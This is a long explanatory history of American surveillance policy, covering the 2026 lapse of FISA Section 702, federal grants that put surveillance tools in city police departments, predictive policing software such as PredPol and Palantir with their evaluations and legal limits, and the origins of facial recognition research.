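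The FBI's own rules better explain the drop in searches, though the FISA court deserves some credit because it had repeatedly criticized the bureau's searches. Searches fell most steeply after the default settings changed in 2021. Penalties introduced in 2023 probably made agents more cautious, and some talked about "FISA jail." The 2024 law made many of these rules permanent and may have kept the numbers low by requiring approval for each search. But the DOJ Office of the Inspector General warns that nobody has analyzed the causes, and some officials fear that agents now skip searches they should run.

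Among the searches that Justice Department lawyers reviewed, the share that failed the legal standard also fell, from about 9.4 percent in 2021 to less than 1 percent in the year after the law passed.

But the totals for 2024 and 2025 are incomplete. In August 2024 the department discovered that an FBI search tool let agents pick out people who had been in contact with a target and read their messages. The FBI had not treated these searches as queries, so agents ran them without a lawyer's approval, a written reason or a record. The FBI switched the tool off in early 2025 and later restored it with the usual checks. The tool only narrowed the results of an earlier search, so it probably did not replace most of the missing queries. It is not known how many Americans' messages agents read this way.

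The rise in 2025 was about a third, though ODNI calls it slight. Batches, which accounted for 3,486 approved queries that year, could explain part of the rise, but there is no comparable figure for 2024.

Both sides of the debate over warrants cite the decline in searches. Opponents of a warrant rule say it shows that the reforms worked. Just Security argues that a few thousand searches a year would no longer overwhelm the courts, and that most proposals would require a warrant only after the FBI had confirmed that the American was in contact with a target. This is persuasive about the workload but does not address how long an agent might wait in an urgent case. A warrant amendment failed in the House in April 2024 on a 212–212 tie.

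### The oversight board loses its quorum

In September 2023 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board recommended, by three votes to two, requiring FISA court approval for US-person queries. In January 2025 President Trump removed the three Democrats who made up that majority. That left one member, but the board needs three to open investigations or adopt formal reports. A federal judge ruled in May that two of the removals were illegal, but an appeals court put the ruling on hold.

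A 2026 report on Section 702, issued under the name of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), credits advance approval with reducing the FBI's violations. This agrees with the inspector general's findings, but the report has less authority than the 2014 one, which came from a full board with members of both parties.

### The law lapses and collection continues

The 2024 law renewed Section 702 for two years, and Congress later moved the deadline to June 12, 2026. The House rejected an extension on June 11, and Section 702 then lapsed for the first time since 2008. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) links the failed extension to Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a housing finance official, to oversee the intelligence agencies, which turned Democrats against renewal. The privacy group EPIC, in *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House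 Votes Against Extension* (2026), blames Republican leaders for refusing to allow votes on reforms.

Collection continued because of a transition clause in the 2008 act. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the clause keeps existing orders in force until they expire. Lawmakers and congressional aides have said that the FISA court approved a one-year certification in March 2026, so the program can run until March 2027. The government had not published the order by late June. The American Prospect (2026), citing the *New York Times*, dates the order to March 17 and adds that the judge objected to the filtering tools agencies had built to process the data.

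Companies must still comply with orders they received before the lapse, and they keep their protection from lawsuits. In 2008 the FISA court relied on similar wording to enforce orders issued under a surveillance law that had since expired. It was less clear whether agencies could add new foreign targets under the old certification, a question Defense One (2026) raised in June.

A sunset clause is meant to give Congress leverage, because an agency that wants to keep its powers has to accept a deal. The transition clause weakened that leverage by delaying the real deadline nine months. Once the certification expires, the government will generally need probable cause and an individual order for each target, and it could not meet those requirements for anywhere near 350,000 people.

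On June 6 the Republican chairs of the Senate Intelligence and Judiciary committees urged the administration to draft an executive order authorizing surveillance to fill any gap without going through Congress. That would have returned the program to roughly its 2001 footing. Tech Policy Press' *Stop the FISA Fearmongering and Allow Fair Votes on Reforms* argues that companies would be very unlikely to obey such an order.

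In November the director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the CIA director asked Congress to restore the law, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). One bill would renew it unchanged, and another would add a warrant requirement. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to attach renewal to the annual defense bill before the new Democratic majority, which would probably demand reforms, takes office. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that two senior Democrats, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, were also pressing for a vote in the outgoing Congress. As of November 18 it was undecided whether the defense bill would include Section 702, and an account published on December 4 reported no later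 decision. The new Congress meets in January 2027, about ten weeks before the certification is due to expire.

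## Federal grants bring military tools to cities, 2001–2021

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress greatly increased grants to states and cities because it believed local police would have to help prevent the next attack. Local police used some of this money to buy surveillance equipment. *Surveillance Policy Making by Procurement* (Crump, 2016) adds up the largest programs. Between 2003 and 2014, the Department of Homeland Security awarded $9.9 billion through its program for states, $8.4 billion through its program for high-risk cities, and nearly $2.9 billion to ports. Nobody knows how much of this paid for surveillance, because few programs record what recipients buy. One Justice Department program does, and in 2012 alone 113 state and local governments used it to buy license plate readers.

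### How a grant moves a tool

Congress creates a program to protect cities or ports from terrorism. Homeland Security lists the equipment the money can buy, which has included phone surveillance gear, devices that extract data from phones, and cameras. A police department writes an application that fits the program's priorities. If the department wins the grant, the city council votes to accept the money, and the department buys the equipment from a vendor. The federal rules for the grants Crump studied did not require elected officials to take part.

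Crump examined Seattle, Oakland and San Diego in detail, and Tacoma more briefly.

| City | Tool | Federal money | What elected officials knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle, 2010 | Small drone | $82,500 from a 2008 counterterrorism grant | The whole grant, about $3.6 million, would train first responders |
| Seattle, 2012 | Wireless network with 30 cameras | Nearly $5 million for port security | The cameras would watch port facilities and the shoreline |
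| Oakland, 2010 | Center combining the city's and port's cameras and sensors | $2.9 million for port security | The center might eventually cover the whole city |
| San Diego, 2007 | Face recognition for patrol officers | $418,000 from the Justice Department | Very little until the press reported it in 2013 |
| Tacoma, 2013 | Cell-site simulator | About $190,000 for port security | The device would help against homemade bombs |

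Seattle's drone, far less capable than a military one, weighed about two pounds, flew for ten minutes and was too loud to spy on anyone secretly. Council members learned of it from news reports in 2012, after the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued for a federal list of drone operators. The mayor canceled the program in February 2013, a day after a hostile public hearing. The camera network failed soon afterward. Police had also put cameras in residential parts of downtown that had no port facilities to protect, and reporters then discovered that the network could track any device with wi-fi.

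Oakland's staff were open about their plans, but the council paid little attention. A committee approved the center in less than two minutes without asking a question, and the full council passed it in a single vote with 64 other items. In 2013, a few weeks after Snowden's first disclosures, staff asked for up to $2 million more. This time residents objected, and 149 of them had signed up to speak at one meeting by March 2014. The council restricted the center to the port, disconnected forty traffic cameras and barred staff from sharing data without its permission.

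Police officers in San Diego could photograph someone on the street and compare the face with local booking photos in about fifteen seconds. They used tablets that a regional police data agency had obtained for officers who handled terrorism tips. By 2013, 178 of these tablets were in use. Police held nine of the fifteen votes on the committee that supervised the agency. A review proposed giving elected officials a majority, but police chiefs objected and got an even split instead. In 2015 the board adopted fairly strict rules, which limited the tool mostly to people whom officers had detained on reasonable suspicion and could not otherwise identify.

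Tacoma is the clearest example of function creep. Its police never used their cell-site simulator to find a bomb, but they used it 168 times in cases ranging from murder to the theft of a city laptop.

### Why the budget check weakens

A city council usually learns about a police purchase because it has to pay for it. Members must choose between a drone and a library or a road repair, so someone is likely to ask what the drone is for. A grant removes that choice, because the city cannot spend the money on the library, and refusing it saves local taxpayers nothing. Before Oakland's 2013 vote, council member Libby Schaaf warned that the city might lose "valuable resources" if the council did not give its approval that night. Seattle's mayor, Ed Murray, later said of federal funds that "we go after the money, maybe without thinking through" whether the city wants the equipment.

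*Federal Programs and the Real Cost of Policing* (Harmon, 2015) argues more broadly that such programs lower the financial cost of policing to a city while ignoring its harms, including lost privacy. The grants also blur responsibility, because federal officials paid for the tools without asking for rules on their use, and local officials accepted them without writing any. When residents got angry, they blamed the city council.

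Crump chose her cities because journalists or activists had exposed them, and she acknowledges that these cases cannot prove what caused the lapses. Oakland fits the argument least well, because its council had an accurate description and could just as easily have approved a locally funded purchase without much scrutiny. Still, it seems the city would not have thought of the center if the grant program had not favored regional projects.

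Some recent grants carry political conditions. In June 2026 the Justice Department announced nearly $300 million for two to four "model cities." The cities can spend the money on plate readers, drones and artificial intelligence systems, but they must agree to cooperate with federal immigration enforcement, according to *Trump Administration Hijacks Police Grants to Leverage Local Police* (Stanley, 2026). Stanley works for the ACLU, which opposes the program. A council that accepts the money would therefore be deciding on immigration policy as well as equipment.

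### Fusion centers

Grants also paid for fusion centers, which are state or city offices where federal and local agencies pool intelligence. Local police were supposed to learn about national threats there and pass on what they noticed on patrol.

In October 2012 a Senate subcommittee published its investigation of the centers' work. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anti-terror data centers criticized* (2012), its staff reviewed the centers' intelligence reports from April 2009 through April 2010 and found none that had uncovered a terrorist threat, nor any case in which a center had helped disrupt an active plot. Much of the intelligence was late or "shoddy," and some of it threatened civil liberties. Homeland Security could not say what the centers had cost, and its estimates ranged from $289 million to $1.4 billion.

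The department called the report out of date, inaccurate and misleading, according to FCW's *Panel hits DHS on fusion centers* (2012). Officials credited the centers with helping to uncover a 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway. The subcommittee's parent committee then denounced the report and praised the centers' role in "many recent terrorism cases," a response that the ACLU's Dansky criticized in *Senate Homeland Security Committee Misses the Mark* (2012). The investigators had concentrated on thirteen months of written reports, so they may have missed help that officers gave one another informally. But a program that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars should have had more evidence of its usefulness in its own files.

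Records show that one such center, in Maryland, collected about 35 million license plate readings in the first five months of 2012, the overwhelming majority of them from drivers whom nobody suspected of anything. Crump reports that 59 readings matched cars registered to people on a watch list for violent gangs and terrorist groups. About 90,000 concerned suspended or revoked licenses or missed emissions tests.

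### Surplus military equipment

The Defense Department also gives surplus equipment directly to police through the 1033 program, named after a section of the law that created it. Nearly 10,000 jurisdictions have received more than $7 billion worth of equipment since 1996, according to the ACLU's Lawrence and O'Brien. Most debate about the program concerns rifles and armored vehicles, but the Pentagon has also supplied surveillance equipment, and in December 2014 local police held 44,275 of its night vision goggles.

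Researchers disagree about how the equipment affects crime and police use of force. Two economics papers concluded that it reduced crime, and the Justice Department cited them in 2017 when President Trump lifted President Obama's restrictions on the program. A scholar of police militarization writes in Route Fifty's *Police with Lots of Military Gear Kill Civilians More Often* (2020) that departments with more of the equipment kill more civilians. However, the economist Ajilore found that departments that acquired military vehicles had fewer use-of-force incidents.

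Part of the explanation is bad data. The two papers relied on records the government released in 2014. *Counterevidence of crime-reduction effects from federal grants of military equipment* (2021) found flaws in those records by comparing them with more detailed audits, and found no evidence in the better data that the equipment reduced crime. The political scientist Kenneth Lowande reached a similar conclusion. He also thinks the same data problems weaken the studies that link the equipment to police violence, according to the University of Michigan's *Seizing military weapons does not increase violent crime nor risk police safety* (2020).

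The studies also measure different outcomes, and a department could use force less often but still kill more people. Departments request the equipment, so those that receive a lot of it may already have been more violent, or have faced more violence, than others. The claim that the program cuts crime has held up least well so far, but it is also uncertain whether the program makes police more deadly.

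### Aerial cameras, from Iraq to Baltimore

Ross McNutt's surveillance plane reached Baltimore without any federal grant. Military analysts had used his cameras in Iraq to investigate roadside bombings, running the images backward from an explosion to see where the people who planted the bomb had come from. In Baltimore, his company's analysts did the same with shootings.

Laura and John Arnold, a billionaire couple from Texas, paid for the 2016 flights through a local charitable foundation. Because the police did not have to ask the city's spending board for money, they could keep the flights secret until Bloomberg Businessweek revealed them that August. The private gift weakened budget oversight even more than a federal grant would have, since the Seattle and Oakland councils at least voted to accept their grants.

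The second attempt was public. In April 2020 the spending board approved a six-month pilot. EFF puts the Arnolds' contribution to the program at $3.7 million. From May through October, planes photographed about 90 percent of the city for up to twelve hours a day. Police could use the images only to investigate murders, shootings, armed robberies and carjackings. Each person appeared as a single dot, so analysts identified people by following the dots to street cameras and license plate readers.

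The pilot was a poor test of whether the planes reduced crime. They flew only in daylight and decent weather, and the pandemic was changing crime across American cities at the time. Evaluators could count the cases in which the images gave detectives a lead, but they could not easily determine how many of those cases detectives would have solved anyway.

A group of Black community activists sued before the flights began. A trial judge and then an appeals panel refused to stop the program. In June 2021, in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department*, the full appeals court ruled for the activists, eight to seven, holding that searching the program's record of people's movements without a warrant violates the Fourth Amendment. The majority relied on *Carpenter*, the Supreme Court's 2018 decision on phone location records. Unlike a police helicopter that follows one suspect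 for a short time, Baltimore's program recorded nearly everyone's movements, and the city kept the records for 45 days. People appeared only as dots, but someone who starts each morning from the same house is easy to identify.

The dissenters argued that the images showed only fragments of a person's day and that the court was taking a tool away from a city with more than 300 murders a year. They had a point about the fragments, because the planes could not photograph people at night, so analysts had to find each person again the next morning. But the images covered hundreds of thousands of people whom nobody suspected, and police could decide later whom to follow.

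When the ruling came, the planes had not flown for almost eight months. The city had canceled the contract in February 2021 and deleted most of the images, keeping only those connected to about 200 cases. The decision still binds police in five states, from Maryland to South Carolina.

### Local surveillance ordinances

In response to disputes over drones and cameras, Seattle's council passed the first local law, in 2013, requiring city departments to get approval before acquiring surveillance equipment. A department must explain where and how it will use the equipment, how that use will affect privacy, how long it will keep the data and who will see it. Other cities later passed similar laws. Typically, before a purchase, the police publish a report on the tool's likely effects, members of the public comment, and the council votes. Unlike a budget vote, this process is required even when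 outside funding pays for the equipment.

In the first two years after Seattle passed its ordinance, the police submitted no requests. Crump could not tell whether they had stopped buying surveillance equipment or were using the exemptions. One exemption covers temporary use in a criminal investigation based on reasonable suspicion, which could include much of police work. The law also left out software, applying only to equipment. A lawyer at the state's ACLU thought the camera network would probably be running without the ordinance. The lawyer also noted that police had consulted privacy activists and the council about face recognition software, although the law did not require it.

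Oakland instead created a permanent privacy commission of residents in January 2016. Its forerunner had met dozens of times to write rules for the port center, and both city staff and critics accepted them. Crump doubts that many cities have enough residents willing to give up their evenings for this work.

San Diego passed a surveillance ordinance in 2022, after learning that police were using cameras in streetlights the city had bought to save energy. Departments had a year to submit the tools they already used, but they had hundreds, and the council had to extend the deadline.

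The police object that these laws delay useful tools and leave the decision to people who know little about them. San Diego's chiefs made the second argument when they defended their votes on the regional committee. The first has some merit. Seattle's wireless network would have let emergency crews communicate when the phone system was overloaded, as it was in New York on September 11, and the city lost that ability along with the cameras. Grant deadlines are also short, and Oakland's staff told the council about their application only three days before it was due. But secrecy was the main reason Seattle lost the network, and an early vote on the communications system alone might have saved it.

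San Francisco's experience shows how such a law can weaken. Its 2019 ordinance required approval for new surveillance tools, yet in 2020 police used a business district's cameras for more than a week to watch protests against police violence. EFF says this broke the law, but a judge ruled for the city in 2022 because police had used the same cameras before the ordinance took effect. In March 2024 the city's voters approved a measure that lets police use a new tool for up to a year before submitting a policy for it.

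## Crime prediction between the battlefield and the police, 2006–2026

Much of the equipment that cities bought with federal grants records what people do. Predictive policing software uses such records to forecast where crime will occur or who will be involved. Critics often describe it as counterinsurgency brought home from Iraq. That description fits Palantir well, since the data analysis company served intelligence agencies before city police, but it mostly does not fit PredPol, which became the best-known American crime forecasting product.

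### Army grants and Los Angeles burglaries

The case for a military origin rests mainly on funding. In May 2006 two UCLA professors, the mathematician Andrea Bertozzi and the anthropologist Jeffrey Brantingham, won an Army Research Office grant for statistical work with uses in counterterrorism, according to Truthout's *From Fallujah to the San Fernando Valley*. Galstyan, Bertozzi and colleagues (2011) describe a military project that aimed to track an unfolding terrorist plan much as existing methods track a moving vehicle. In 2012 Brantingham and George Mohler, a former UCLA researcher, incorporated PredPol. Truthout concludes that the software grew out of military research on insurgents.

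The team's own papers suggest the opposite order. *Self-Exciting Point Process Modeling of Crime* (2011), by Mohler, Short and colleagues, adapts a method that seismologists use to forecast aftershocks and tests it on 5,376 burglaries in the San Fernando Valley. The Army and Air Force helped pay for the work, but so did the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency.

The group also applied the method to 15,977 deadly incidents in Iraq. Lewis, Mohler and colleagues explain in *Self-Exciting Point Process Models of Civilian Deaths in Iraq* that they had to adapt the Los Angeles burglary analysis because political decisions and troop levels kept changing the underlying rate of violence. Bertozzi, Brantingham and Mohler wrote in their final report to the Army, *Dynamic Models of Insurgent Activity* (2014), that their crime models were already in use in more than 30 cities and that the project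 had extended the ideas to insurgents abroad.

Even Truthout's best quotation fits this order. In a 2009 report to the military, the researchers promised that their work with the Los Angeles police "will provide the Army with a plethora of new data-intensive predictive algorithms."

Other military researchers borrowed from criminology. Anselin, Meyer and colleagues surveyed crime-mapping methods for the Army in *Actionable Cultural Understanding for Support to Tactical Operations (ACUSTO)* (2009) and reasoned that insurgents could be studied like street gangs. Criminologists who analyzed roadside bombings in Iraq started from the finding that burglary risk rises near a recent break-in and then fades. A 2013 police guide from RAND, a research organization, lists a project to locate roadside bombs in Iraq alongside cases from Memphis and Nashville.

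Police also had civilian examples to follow. *Policing Predictive Policing* (Ferguson, 2017) traces prediction in criminal justice to sociologists in Chicago who studied parole in the late 1920s. Hot-spot policing, which concentrates patrols on the few places with the most crime, spread in the 1990s as departments computerized their records. When Charlie Beck, then chief of detectives in Los Angeles, promoted prediction to other police leaders in 2009, he cited Walmart and Amazon as models. The next year his department received $3 million from the Justice Department's research arm for work that included crime prediction.

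The Army therefore helped pay for the mathematics behind PredPol, but there is no sign that it had a working version before Los Angeles did. Without the Army's money, PredPol might have arrived later. Police would probably still have bought forecasting software, since IBM and HunchLab's makers were selling it too.

### Palantir moves from intelligence agencies to city police

Palantir developed its software with intelligence analysts and had a working product in intelligence before it moved into policing. Its early investors included In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture capital fund. The software joins separate databases, so a search for one person also brings up linked addresses, vehicles, phone numbers and associates. American forces used it in Iraq and Afghanistan, and the Los Angeles police began using it in 2009.

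In New Orleans, Palantir provided its software free from 2012 as part of the mayor's campaign to reduce murders. Analysts used it to map connections among people involved in shootings and to identify others who might shoot someone or get shot. Because the software was a gift, the city council did not have to vote on it, and members told The Verge in 2018 that they had not known about it. Palantir had published an account of the work in 2014, which Ferguson cites, but that was not a substitute for a public vote. The city let the agreement lapse soon after The Verge's report.

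As with Baltimore's surveillance planes, a private company brought the tool to the police. The transfer is easier to prove than PredPol's because Palantir gave police much the same software that intelligence analysts had used.

### How PredPol ranks city blocks

PredPol divided a city into boxes about 500 feet on a side. Each night it used the type, place and time of recorded crimes to estimate how much crime to expect in each box, then marked the riskiest boxes on a map for the next day's shifts. Officers were supposed to "get in the box" when they had time between calls.

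The formula appears in Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*. It adds a background rate for each box to a temporary rise after each crime there:

**λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))**

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| λₙ(t) | Expected crimes per day in box n at time t |
| μₙ | Background rate of box n, in crimes per day |
| Σ | Sum over all earlier crimes in the box |
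| tᵢ | Time of earlier crime number i |
| θ | Average number of further crimes that one crime directly sets off |
| ω | Speed at which the extra risk fades; 1/ω is the average delay in days |
| e | The mathematical constant 2.718... |

Suppose each crime sets off 0.2 more on average (θ = 0.2), after an average delay of ten days (ω = 0.1). Box A has a background rate of 0.02 crimes a day and had burglaries two days ago and twelve days ago. The recent burglary adds 0.2 × 0.1 × e^(−0.2), or 0.0164, and the older one adds 0.2 × 0.1 × e^(−1.2), or 0.0060. Box A's total is 0.0424 crimes a day, or about one every 24 days. Box B has a higher background rate, 0.03, but no recent crime, so its total is also 0.03. The software ranks A above B today. If neither box has another crime, B overtakes A in about eight days.

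The real software estimated these values from the previous 365 days of records. It started with a guess, calculated how likely each crime was to have followed from an earlier one, and used the results to improve the guess, repeating the last two steps until the values stabilized.

In practice the boxes moved less than expected from the formula. In one Los Angeles division, 97 percent of the software's boxes were in the same place the next day, compared with 27 percent of those chosen by a human analyst. After a month, 62 percent of the software's boxes were still there. Much of PredPol's output was therefore close to an ordinary map of long-term hot spots.

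### How patrols change the crime record

PredPol could learn only from recorded crime, and police record some crimes only because an officer is there to see them. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats a good objection to the earthquake comparison, which is that nothing detects crimes wherever they happen the way seismographs detect earthquakes.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) shows how crime records can keep sending police back to the same neighborhood. In the paper's simplest model, one officer covers two neighborhoods and visits one each day, with the odds set in proportion to each one's recorded crimes. Any crime the officer finds is added to the record, which makes a return visit more likely. Suppose a visit turns up crime 10 percent of the time in the first neighborhood and 11 percent in the second. If visits were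 proportional to those rates, the second would get about 52 percent of them, but in the long run it gets all of them.

Crimes that residents report weaken this loop, because they enter the record no matter where the officer goes. If reported and discovered crimes carry equal weight, the paper's formula gives the second neighborhood about 54 percent of the visits, which is nearly right. The danger depends heavily on which crimes a department feeds into the software, since victims usually report car thefts but most drug use goes unreported.

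In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran PredPol's published formula on drug crimes recorded by police in Oakland and compared the forecasts with an estimate of where drug users lived, based on health survey data. Police following the forecasts would have targeted Black residents about twice as often as white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. When the researchers assumed that extra patrols would find extra crime, the formula selected the same neighborhoods even more often.

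This was a simulation, and PredPol said it advised customers against forecasting drug crime. But The Markup, a news organization that investigates technology, found four police agencies that did so anyway. Crime reports are also incomplete. Victims told police about fewer than a third of property crimes in 2020, and white victims of violence were less likely to report it than Black or Latino victims.

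In 2021, The Markup and Gizmodo analyzed 5.9 million PredPol crime forecasts that they had found on an unsecured server. The forecasts covered 38 American police agencies over nearly three years. In 20 of the 38 jurisdictions, most white residents lived in areas that received fewer forecasts than the local median. The same was true of most Black residents in only four. PredPol replied that it used no racial data and directed police toward the people most at risk of becoming victims.

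That reply has some merit, because a poor neighborhood with many burglaries has a claim to protection. A map of forecasts can't show whether patrols protected residents or just stopped them more often. Few departments would say whether officers had followed the forecasts, and in the 11 that supplied arrest records, arrests in the marked areas were no more common on days with a forecast. Still, the company had reason to examine the problem further, because its founders had calculated in 2018 that the software would have given Latino residents of Indianapolis two to four times as much patrol as white residents. They also devised a correction that spread the forecasts more evenly but made them less accurate, and the company did not adopt it.

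### Did the forecasts reduce crime?

PredPol's main evidence came from trials totaling 510 days in three Los Angeles police divisions between 2011 and 2013. Every day, a crime analyst and the software each marked boxes on a separate map, and a random draw decided which map officers received. The officers did not know whether their map came from the analyst or the software.

The software's forecasts were more accurate than the analysts'. In the Southwest Division, on days when officers did not use the software's map, 4.7 percent of the target crimes fell inside its boxes. Under the same conditions, 2.1 percent fell inside the analyst's boxes, and about 1 percent would have fallen inside random boxes. In two districts of Kent, in England, the software's figures were 9.8 and 6.8 percent, compared with 6.8 and 4.0 percent for analysts.

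The evidence that the forecasts reduced crime is much weaker. Mohler and colleagues reported a 7.4 percent reduction, but that figure compares average patrol time in the software's boxes with no patrol there, not the software with the analysts. More patrol time went with less crime on both software days and analyst days, but only the software result was statistically significant. The difference between the two results is smaller than its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. In the Foothill Division, Mohler and colleagues counted 346 target crimes on 62 software days and 347 on 62 analyst days.

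Patrol time was not random either, because officers visited boxes when they were free. Officers have more free time on quiet days, so patrols could seem to reduce crime even if they had no effect. The authors disclosed that two of them had founded PredPol and three others were advisers to it.

RAND ran a more independent test in Shreveport, Louisiana, in 2012. For seven months, three police districts used monthly property crime forecasts from a different model, while three similar districts used conventional hot-spot maps. RAND found no significant difference in crime, but six districts were too few to detect a modest effect, and not all commanders used the forecasts as planned. In a later experiment in Philadelphia, property crime fell by about 31 percent where marked cars patrolled the predicted areas, but the areas were so small and had so few crimes that the result was not statistically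 significant.

In 2023 the newsroom behind the 2021 analysis compared 23,631 PredPol forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, with later crime reports. Fewer than 100 forecasts were correct, or less than half a percent. This is compatible with the Los Angeles results, which measure something different. In the Southwest test, the software drew up to 4,680 boxes and correctly predicted 46 crimes, or about one crime per hundred boxes. A box can be several times riskier than a random one and still have no crime on almost every shift. An officer who keeps finding nothing there has little reason to go back, and a Plainfield captain said his department had hardly used the forecasts.

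### Lists of people

Ferguson describes how crime prediction expanded from where property crime was likely to where violent crime was likely, and then to individuals, with less research behind each step. This is function creep in a method, since success at forecasting burglaries is weak evidence that the method can predict who will shoot someone.

In 2013 the Chicago police began using a list of 426 people whom a model rated most likely to be involved in gun violence. The model relied on arrest records, especially arrests alongside someone who later became a homicide victim. RAND found that people on the list were no less likely to be shot than similar people who were not on it, but were nearly three times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. The evaluators suspected that detectives had used a list meant for prevention to look for suspects. Only 3 of the city's 405 homicide victims over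 the following year were on the list.

Later versions of the list scored about 400,000 people. The *Chicago Sun-Times* found that 85 percent of those with the highest scores were Black men, some of whom had no violent record. The police stopped using the list in November 2019. Two months later, the city's inspector general reported that the scores had been unreliable and had counted arrests that never led to a conviction.

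Los Angeles used Palantir's software for a similar purpose in Operation LASER. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *The Los Angeles Smart Policing Initiative* presents the program as an attempt to reduce shootings in the Newton Division, which ranked third for gun violence among the city's 21 divisions in 2011. Officers gave people points for gang membership, violent crimes and being on parole, and sent patrols bulletins about those with the most points. People also got a point each time an officer stopped them, so one stop could help justify the next, repeating the patrol problem at the level of a single person.

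The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, had a more direct link to the security agencies. The *Tampa Bay Times* reported in 2020 that a former federal counterterrorism analyst ran its intelligence unit, with a former Army intelligence officer as deputy. Deputies made more than 12,500 checks on people the office expected to commit crimes, and at least a tenth of those people were minors. In a 2024 settlement, the office admitted that the program had violated residents' constitutional rights.

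### How the American programs ended

In March 2019 the inspector general for the Los Angeles police published an audit of both of the department's prediction programs. Officers had chosen LASER's "chronic offenders" inconsistently, and 44 percent of them had either no arrests for violent crime or only one. The department ended LASER the next month. The inspector general could not tell whether PredPol worked, because the records of how long officers had spent in the boxes PredPol flagged were unreliable. The police chief dropped PredPol in April 2020, citing the pandemic's effect on the budget.

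In June 2020, Santa Cruz, California, became the first American city to ban predictive policing, which it had also been the first to adopt. Its police had already stopped using PredPol in 2017, so the ban mainly prevented a return. The council can still approve a system if it finds good evidence that the technology works and will not perpetuate bias. Elsewhere, departments often just stopped paying for the software, which a deputy chief in Elgin, Illinois, called "bias-by-proxy." Only 13 of the 38 agencies in the 2021 analysis answered The Markup's questions, and most of those said they no longer used it.

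PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, a company best known for gunshot detectors, hired its engineers and took over its customers and patents. SoundThinking had bought HunchLab in 2018. It now sells crime forecasts in ResourceRouter, a product it markets as a way to manage patrols. A city that bans "predictive policing" has to define the term broadly enough to cover such a product.

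Palantir's police work also continued in immigration enforcement. In 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement gave the company a contract worth about $30 million for a system to help select people for deportation and track their cases. In January 2026 the news site 404 Media described a Palantir tool called ELITE, which shows agents a map of possible targets and scores how likely each person is to live at a listed address. Like PredPol, it directs officers to particular neighborhoods, but it does not forecast crime.

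### Germany and the EU set legal limits

Police in the German state of Hesse had used Palantir's software, under the name hessenDATA, to combine and analyze police records since 2017. In February 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the laws allowing such analysis in Hesse and Hamburg were unconstitutional. The judges reasoned that software can produce new knowledge about people, including witnesses and victims, by combining their records, so the analysis is a separate intrusion even if police obtained every record lawfully.

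The court's ruling has so far done more to regulate the use of Palantir's software in Germany than to reduce it. The court held that police may use the software but need stronger grounds as the data grow broader and the methods more complex, and that the most intrusive analysis requires a specific danger to something as important as a person's life. It voided Hamburg's law and gave Hesse until the end of September to write a narrower one. Hesse did so and kept the software. Bavaria and North Rhine-Westphalia also adopted it, and Baden-Württemberg's parliament authorized it in November 2025. Civil liberties lawyers have brought new complaints against several of these state laws.

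The EU's AI Act goes further on predictions about individuals. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) has banned AI systems that assess a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime. The same article limits live facial recognition.

Police could get around the word "solely" by adding a little other evidence to a profile. Chicago's list would probably have been illegal under this rule, because it rated people without a particular crime to investigate. PredPol's boxes would generally have been legal, because PredPol rated places. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, so it would not stop an intelligence agency from developing a method that the police may not use.

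### Britain keeps forecasting

Kent's police used PredPol for five years and dropped it in 2018, saying it was hard to show that the software had reduced crime. Other British forces kept forecasting with their own systems. Amnesty International reported in February 2025 that almost three-quarters of the country's police forces had used some kind of crime prediction, and that 11 had used tools that assess individuals. That spring the campaign group Statewatch revealed that the Ministry of Justice was studying whether official data could predict who would commit murder. The ministry had renamed the study from the "homicide prediction project" to "sharing data to improve risk assessment." It said the work was only research.

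Britain has no equivalent of Article 5(1)(d), and its government has encouraged crime prediction. In August 2025 the government announced £4 million for prototypes of a map that would forecast crime across England and Wales, with the full system due by 2030. Its January 2026 plan for police reform added £115 million over three years for AI in policing, including a national center to develop and test tools for every force.

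## Facial recognition moves from intelligence research to police databases, 1963–2019

The evidence for a secret origin is stronger for facial recognition than for PredPol. In 1963 an organization that was almost certainly a CIA front received the first known proposal for a machine that could recognize faces. But few people saw the results, and many of the products that police later bought were based on university research that the Defense Department funded and tested in the 1990s.

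### What Bledsoe's system measured

Woodrow Bledsoe, a mathematician, had left a nuclear weapons laboratory to start a company in Palo Alto, California. In *A Facial Recognition Project Report* (1963), he proposed to the King-Hurley Research Group that his company study whether a machine could match photographs taken from a single angle. In his second report, from March 1964, he considered different angles and lighting, and concluded that machine recognition of a large sample of people was "beyond the state of the art."

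The notes published with Bledsoe's reports cite a 1978 *Washington Post* article and a 1979 book that identify King-Hurley as a CIA front. The CIA has refused to confirm or deny that it has the reports, and nobody outside the agency knows what it wanted the system for.

The University of Texas' *In Memoriam Woodrow Wilson Bledsoe* explains how his later system worked. An operator marked points on each photograph with an electronic tablet, such as the centers of the pupils and the corners of the eyes. The computer used these points to calculate 20 distances, including the width of the mouth. Those distances change when a person turns their head, so the program estimated the head's position and corrected for it, using a standard head derived from measurements of seven real heads. It then returned the stored photographs with the most similar distances.

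Operators could process about 40 pictures an hour. At that rate, one operator would need more than twelve years of full-time work to enter a million photographs.

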